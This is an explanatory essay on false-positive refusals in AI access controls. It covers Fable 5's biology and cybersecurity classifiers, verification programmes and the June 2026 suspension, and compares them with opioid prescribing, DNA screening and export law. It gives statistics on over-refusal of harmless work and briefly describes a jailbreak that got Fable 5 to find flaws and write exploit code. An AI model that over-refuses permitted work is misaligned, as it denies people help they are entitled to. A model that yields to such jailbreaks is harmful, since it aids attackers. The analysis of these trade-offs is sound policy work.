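Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers have a safety margin, which means they block some requests that the company knows are probably harmless. A prompt that gets slightly past the classifier will then usually still reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

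Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the company didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate that work from ordinary biology. The alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months.

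In a small test at the time, an anonymous tester, seconds0, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 in virology, the more dangerous subject. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Anthropic's own description.

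When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user still gets an answer because the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model, much as a doctor might offer a milder painkiller. The weaker model is probably good enough for a question about a blood test, but a user with a hard research problem may have chosen Fable because it is more capable.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Fable should now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model. Anthropic said at the time that this left Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic has since begun to enrol scientists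 in a separate verification programme.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic says that anyone can use its general models to review code, repair known flaws and look for flaws in their own source code, but that its classifiers may interrupt other work, such as analysing malware or confirming that attack code works. Helton (2026), a practitioner who ran into the blocks in April, says in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that AI agents greatly speed up authorised attack testing. Testers whose requests are blocked lose that advantage to attackers who use unrestricted models.

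Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. It also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws. Requests for penetration testing and attack code still go to a weaker model.

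Anthropic gives no starting rate, so users can't work out from the 85% or the 60% how often a harmless request gets blocked. Even a low rate per request can interrupt someone several times a week. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and a working session contains 100 of them. If the errors are independent, 39% of sessions will have at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.995^100). Cutting the rate by 60%, to 0.2%, lowers that to 18%.

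### Applying for access

Users whose work falls inside the blocked area can apply to a trusted access programme, which moves the cost from repeated refusals to a single application. Anthropic publishes how long each decision in its Cyber Verification Program should take:

| Application | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
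| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Two weeks, but demand is causing longer waits |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | None |
| Approval to serve customers | Organisations already in the programme | About one week |

Two days is a short wait for a planned project but a long one for a company that has just discovered an intruder in its network. The company would need to have applied beforehand, and a hospital or small business without its own security team is unlikely to have thought of that.

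Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access at all, even if they can show a passport and a long record of finding and reporting flaws. The rule has a reason, since companies are easier to check and have more to lose, but it excludes independent researchers regardless of their conduct. It also favors applicants who can afford to set up a firm and can wait a year for its registration to count.

Because of the identity check, someone who has no valid government photo ID, or who doesn't want to give a company a picture of their face, can lose access even for defensive work. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, which users have to buy.

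Some applicants can't improve their chances of getting access. Anthropic considers the laws of the place where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable, but if they arise from the country where a security firm operates, the firm can't resolve them by getting better certificates.

Anthropic recommends reapplying after the seven-day wait if something has changed or the evidence is stronger. If the reviewer misread the first application, the applicant may not know what to change. The programme's instructions don't describe a way to appeal to a different reviewer.

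### When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared

In June 2026, even users who had met every requirement lost access to two Anthropic models because the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. The order arrived on 12 June, three days after the models' release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

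The government cited national security. Anthropic says the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that officials had been worried since the spring, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit.

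Researchers at Amazon produced the jailbreak, getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable barely limited what attackers could do on those tasks.

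Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those other public models already pose. He told reporters that almost no one in his field thought the action had a "factual basis". Stamos now works for an AI security company, so he isn't neutral either. The government may also have had intelligence it couldn't publish.

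Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in both industries within days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after first letting some organisations return to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Honest users therefore faced an outage and then more false positives because of a technique that, by Anthropic's account, had exposed only routine defensive work.

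The closest event in medicine is a clinic closing without notice. All its patients lose their prescriber on the same day, including those whose prescriptions were sound, and other doctors in town may be suspicious of them all. Schneberk and colleagues' figures suggest that patients who rely on one prescriber would suffer most. Heavy opioid users who see few prescribers get 86% of their supply from one of them, compared with 56% for doctor shoppers, who also already know other places to ask. Likewise, a company that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost more than one that had spread its work across several providers.

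The comparison has limits. Fable's users could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model the same evening, and losing access did not cause withdrawal. A missed deadline is a far smaller harm than an untreated patient's suicide, though a hospital that relied on the model to find flaws in its network might have been exposed to attack while it was unavailable.

Better records of customers' nationality could have made the June shutdown smaller, because a provider that already had them could have kept serving its verified American customers. The lack of identity checks, which usually seem like a burden on honest users, turned a restriction on some people into a closure for everyone. The same records would also make it easier to exclude people by nationality in future.

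### Making refusals less costly

Anthropic learned in June that users also resent restrictions they can't see. It had at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It then made the restriction visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit is worse than a refusal for an honest user, who may blame their own work for the poor result or rely on an answer they shouldn't trust.

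Providers have a reason to keep some details secret, because an exact explanation would help an attacker rewrite the request. They can still tell the user the general category, whether a weaker model gave the answer, and which programme would lift the block. When they refuse an application, they can tell the applicant which evidence fell short. Similarly, a doctor who refuses a patient because of a score can show the patient the prescriptions behind it, and the patient may be able to point out that one belongs to somebody else.

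An appeal needs to reach someone who didn't make the first decision. Anthropic has part of such a system. According to a company email published by Fintable (2026), approved members of its cybersecurity programme can submit a form when they think a classifier has blocked permitted work, and staff will review the block. Extending this review to rejected applications would help people who have no stronger evidence to submit a week later. Successful appeals would also give a provider a minimum count of its mistakes, though the true number would be much higher because most people who are wrongly refused will rephrase the question or give up.

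While a decision is pending, applicants should keep whatever access their existing evidence justifies. Anthropic does this for organisations that apply for one of its two higher tiers but already qualify for a lower one. This matters even more when a provider takes access away. Unless there are signs of misuse or an immediate danger, the provider could move a customer down a tier, give a date for the final decision and leave time to find an alternative. Similarly, a doctor who takes over a patient on a high dose can continue the prescription for a few weeks while deciding whether to reduce it.

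Governments need a faster option for emergencies, because a jailbreak that exposed a model's most dangerous abilities could do serious damage during a two-week review. They could suspend access first and give reasons within a few days. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process with clear grounds and technical evidence.

Publishing false-positive rates would let outsiders judge whether a safeguard's benefits justify the harm to legitimate users. A single average can hide large differences between groups. In the anonymous test of Fable 5, the overall rate was 36%, but it was 100% in high-school biology and zero in mathematics. A restriction on 0.03% of all traffic may fall almost entirely on one profession. A provider could have experts review a random sample of blocked requests and of all requests in each field, then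 report three figures: the share of harmless requests blocked, the share of blocks that were mistakes, and the share of users who met at least one wrongful block in a month. It should also publish the share of harmful requests that got through, because any provider can reach zero false positives by blocking nothing.

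## Where the comparison with drugs fails

AI access differs from drug supply in several ways, each of which makes some of the drug findings less applicable to AI. The most basic difference is that a tablet can be taken only once, whereas someone who gets an answer from an AI model can send it to a thousand people and still have it.

### Tablets run out and answers don't

A pharmacy that wrongly fills one order in 100 loses about 1% of its tablets, but if a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, the person who received the answer can post it online, and the 99 refusals may then protect nothing.

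Limits on quantity, such as prescribing only a few days' tablets, therefore work poorly in AI systems. A daily limit on answers would slow a company that needs millions of them for distillation, but it wouldn't stop someone who needs only one good answer, such as a laboratory protocol.

Another approach is to control information before anyone can copy it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting newly created biological data into five levels. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of the data, would have no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system and take away only checked results, much as a clinic can make patients take each dose on the premises.

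The proposal can't withdraw data that is already public. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers later trained the model on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest version of an ability the developers had tried to prevent.

Copying matters less when a user needs continuing help, because the user can't ask a saved answer why the next step failed. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* compares a capable model to a technical consultant who refines designs and troubleshoots on demand. Closing the account ends that help, even if the user keeps every earlier answer.

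### When one success is enough

Drug harm grows roughly with the amount diverted. If 100,000 diverted tablets cause ten deaths, 10,000 will cause about one, so a 90% cut in diversion removes about 90% of the harm. The harm from some AI misuse doesn't grow this way, because a single engineered pandemic could do nearly all the damage that several would.

Suppose 20 capable attackers each have a 50% chance of success, and a new safeguard cuts this to 5%. If they act independently, the arithmetic is the same as for one person who asks many gatekeepers. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds falls from nearly 100% (1 − 0.5^20) to about 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

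| Attackers | Chance of at least one success before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 87% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 77% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 64% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The expected number of successes falls by 90% in every row. For ransomware, where each attack adds its own damage, expected damage falls by about the same proportion. But if the first success does most of the harm, a provider facing 20 attackers would have to cut each one's chance of success to about 0.26% to bring the chance that at least one succeeds below 5%.

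Nobody knows which row applies to biological weapons. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build one, so the number of capable attackers may be small. Their chances of success may also not be independent. If all 20 attackers depend on the same jailbreak, and it has a 5% chance of working, the risk that at least one succeeds is 5%, compared with 64% if their chances were independent. But if the jailbreak works, all 20 succeed.

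This arithmetic makes two of the drug findings less applicable to AI. Must-access rules reduced the share of opioid patients with five or more prescribers by 8%. A reduction of that size helps when harm is proportional to the amount of misuse, but it does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe that needs only one success. Concentrating on the heaviest users also makes less sense. The top 1% of prescribers supplied about half of all opioids by dose, so changing their behaviour reduces the total, but a dangerous AI user may send only forty messages.

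An imperfect gate can still be worthwhile. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, consider the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 50 million people. They think it is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity, but even a 10% probability would mean several million expected deaths. Each percentage point cut from the probability of 50 million deaths saves 500,000 lives on average. Reducing the probability from near certainty to 64% would be an enormous benefit, even though disaster would still be more likely than not.

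### Who asks, and who gets hurt

Addiction drives much of the demand for diverted drugs and keeps people searching after a refusal. An AI company therefore can't use the estimate that one person starts heroin for every six who lose legal opioids to predict how many refused users will switch to another model. A curious amateur may give up at once, but a criminal gang or a state agency will keep looking and can pay for the alternative.

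Deterrence may work better on people who aren't in withdrawal. IFP's example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. A small chance of arrest is less likely to deter somebody who needs oxycodone by the evening.

Addiction also creates the pattern of repeat visits that prescription databases are used to find, because someone dependent on opioids has to keep getting more. An attacker can stop asking once they have what they need, so a company that waits for a long history of requests may learn about the attack before that history exists.

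Most people who die from diverted opioids took the drug themselves. A doctor who refuses a patient therefore has to consider how the refusal will affect that patient, and researchers rightly count a later heroin death as a harm of the policy that led to the refusal. In AI-assisted attacks, most of the victims never used the model. A provider can therefore largely ignore how a refusal affects the attacker, which makes refusing more attractive than it is in medicine.

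The distinction between harm to the user and harm to others has exceptions in both fields. A chatbot user who asks about overdose thresholds may intend to harm themselves, and the medical evidence applies to that case with little change. David Kwiatkowski, who stole drugs from hospitals, infected dozens of patients who hadn't misused drugs themselves. Wrongful refusals can also hurt outsiders. If an AI system refuses to help a security tester check a hospital's network, the hospital's patients can be left exposed to an attack.

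### Licences and overnight changes

A pharmacist who knowingly fills a false prescription can lose a licence and go to prison. A model faces no such penalty, and the engineers who set its rules hold no licence that a board could withdraw. The argument for having two gatekeepers is therefore weaker for AI systems, because it depends on each gatekeeper having a separate reason to refuse. A classifier can catch the main model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a bad decision by the company that runs both.

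A single AI model also answers millions of people. Much of the drug research is about differences among doctors, since a patient can search for a lenient one. Within one AI company, the differences are mostly between older and newer models, so the research on doctors is more useful for comparing companies.

Companies can change a model's rules overnight, whereas must-access rules took seven years to spread from two states to thirty-six. This makes a strict rule less risky to try, provided the company is willing to relax it. A company could also apply a new safeguard to randomly chosen accounts and compare them with the rest, which no state could do. Such an experiment would measure wrongful refusals well but would reveal almost nothing about catastrophes, which are too rare to appear in either group.

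### DNA by mail order

Some access controls relevant to AI do restrict a physical product. Someone with a digital design for a virus still needs DNA, which laboratories can order from companies that make it from a text sequence. Those companies can check both the customer and the sequence, as a pharmacist can check both the patient and the drug.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy these materials from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in the laboratory.

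If an order is at least 50 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) long, the supplier must have it checked by a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

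It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' statements that they screened orders, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Edison and colleagues had shown that voluntary checks could achieve little. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered legal fragments of DNA from the 1918 virus and the toxin ricin, using a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and the address of an office without a laboratory. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped fragments, and only one of those asked for evidence of authorisation. After law enforcement had reportedly contacted the companies, the researchers ordered again from eight American ones, all of which shipped without asking questions.

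Several firms told the researchers that they recognised the sequences but shipped them because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. They feared that asking for proof would send customers to less careful competitors. IFP reports that people disputed the methods of a 2025 study of this kind, but that unpublished tests also found screening inadequate. Edison and colleagues report that when France publicised legal controls on certain fragments in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers began adopting screening tools they had previously declined. Voluntary prescription databases had the same weakness until states required doctors to use them.

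The new American policy still leaves large gaps. NTI points out that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and that suppliers who serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

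*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms reported by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt notes that the policy exempts short fragments and that a buyer could split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says it applies only in the United States and does not cover machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties.

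Splitting a DNA order among suppliers is like doctor shopping, since no supplier sees what the others have shipped. Edison and colleagues propose that researchers register the fragments they need. A supplier could then check the registration automatically, and a shared tracking system would look for fragments bought elsewhere. Registration would be more like a prescription than a general customer check is, because it would authorise a specific purchase.

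The benefit of screening DNA orders depends on how many suppliers do it. IFP describes a model in which an attacker chooses a supplier, gets the DNA if the supplier doesn't screen or its screening fails, and may try again after a refusal. In this model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50–60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%.

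A simplified version shows why the response to a blocked order matters so much. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, b the chance that a supplier blocks it, and r the chance that a block ends the attacker's efforts through arrest or discouragement. The chance of eventual success is

s / (s + b × r)

Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders wherever a supplier uses it. At 80% coverage, b is 0.72 and s is 0.28.

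| Suppliers that screen | Eventual success if half of blocks end the effort | Eventual success if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 71% | 99% |
| 80% | 44% | 97% |
| 100% | 18% | 92% |

An ordinary AI refusal belongs in the last column, because the user can rewrite the prompt and carry on. For the most dangerous requests, a provider may gain more by investigating the account after a refusal than by making the refusal slightly more reliable.

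The model is also based on the assumption that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do, because attackers would buy from the others. But the new policy creates a public list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need to comply. This conflict would largely disappear if every supplier had to screen.

DNA screening can stop someone who already has a copy of a model's answer, which no AI safeguard can do. The laboratory work can be an obstacle too. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory work related to making viruses, though models have improved since and this result may already be out of date. In a separate study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.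 A cyberattack needs no physical materials from a supplier, so if access controls fail, there are fewer later chances to stop it.

### Banks and export control

An AI company's relationship with its customers is in some ways more like a bank's than a pharmacist's. US banks must identify customers, watch how their money moves over time and report suspicious activity to the Treasury without telling the customer. An approved AI user likewise passes one check and then makes thousands of requests that nobody reviews individually. US law also protects banks from some lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering, but AI companies are still asking Congress what competition law lets them share.

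IFP argues that customer checks help at least as much through deterrence and monitoring as by stopping bad customers, so counting only the customers stopped can make the checks look ineffective. It cites a study in which AI help cut the cost of checking a DNA customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. A credential that both DNA suppliers and AI companies accepted would let them share that cost. IFP's piece, written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, says the funder is supporting work on such a credential.

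Banks also over-refuse. Some close the accounts of whole groups, such as charities working in war zones, because checking them costs more than the accounts earn. But a bank can sometimes freeze or recover money after a mistake, while an AI company can't take back an answer it has given.

Export controls are designed for the most severe risks. US rules cover technical information as well as goods, and their "catch-all" provisions extend to ordinary items if the exporter knows they will support a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, and that avoiding the facts doesn't exempt exporters. They must resolve warning signs before they ship. The DEA interprets a pharmacist's duty in much the same way.

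Export control law fits chatbots badly. Just Security points out that it was written for separate transfers between known parties, while a model produces unlimited answers for people who may be anonymous. Deciding whether information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from four American developers all produced information that probably fell under arms export rules, without any jailbreak. Nobody built the items described to check that the information was correct.

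An article in Just Security argues that under export law, the company running a closed model is probably the exporter, and that civil liability doesn't depend on fault. A developer could therefore be liable even when a user jailbroke its model, whereas a pharmacist fooled by a good forgery commits no crime under the federal prescription rule. Liability without fault would give companies a strong reason to block whole subjects. The responsible agencies have yet to issue authoritative guidance. But export law does let officials relax controls on items that are available from foreign sources. AI providers face the same question of whether to relax a restriction when an open-weight model can do the same task.

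The best reason to keep the drug comparison is that researchers have measured outcomes both for people who get the drugs and for people who are denied them. They can track prescriptions, pain, overdoses and deaths after a rule changes. Nobody can measure nearly as well how much money launderers get past banks or how many weapons export controls have prevented. The drug evidence is also closest to everyday misuse, such as account sharing or small-scale fraud, where incidents are frequent and preventing one removes roughly its share of the harm. For the few requests where one success could kill thousands of people, DNA screening and export control are better models, though there is much less evidence of how well they work.
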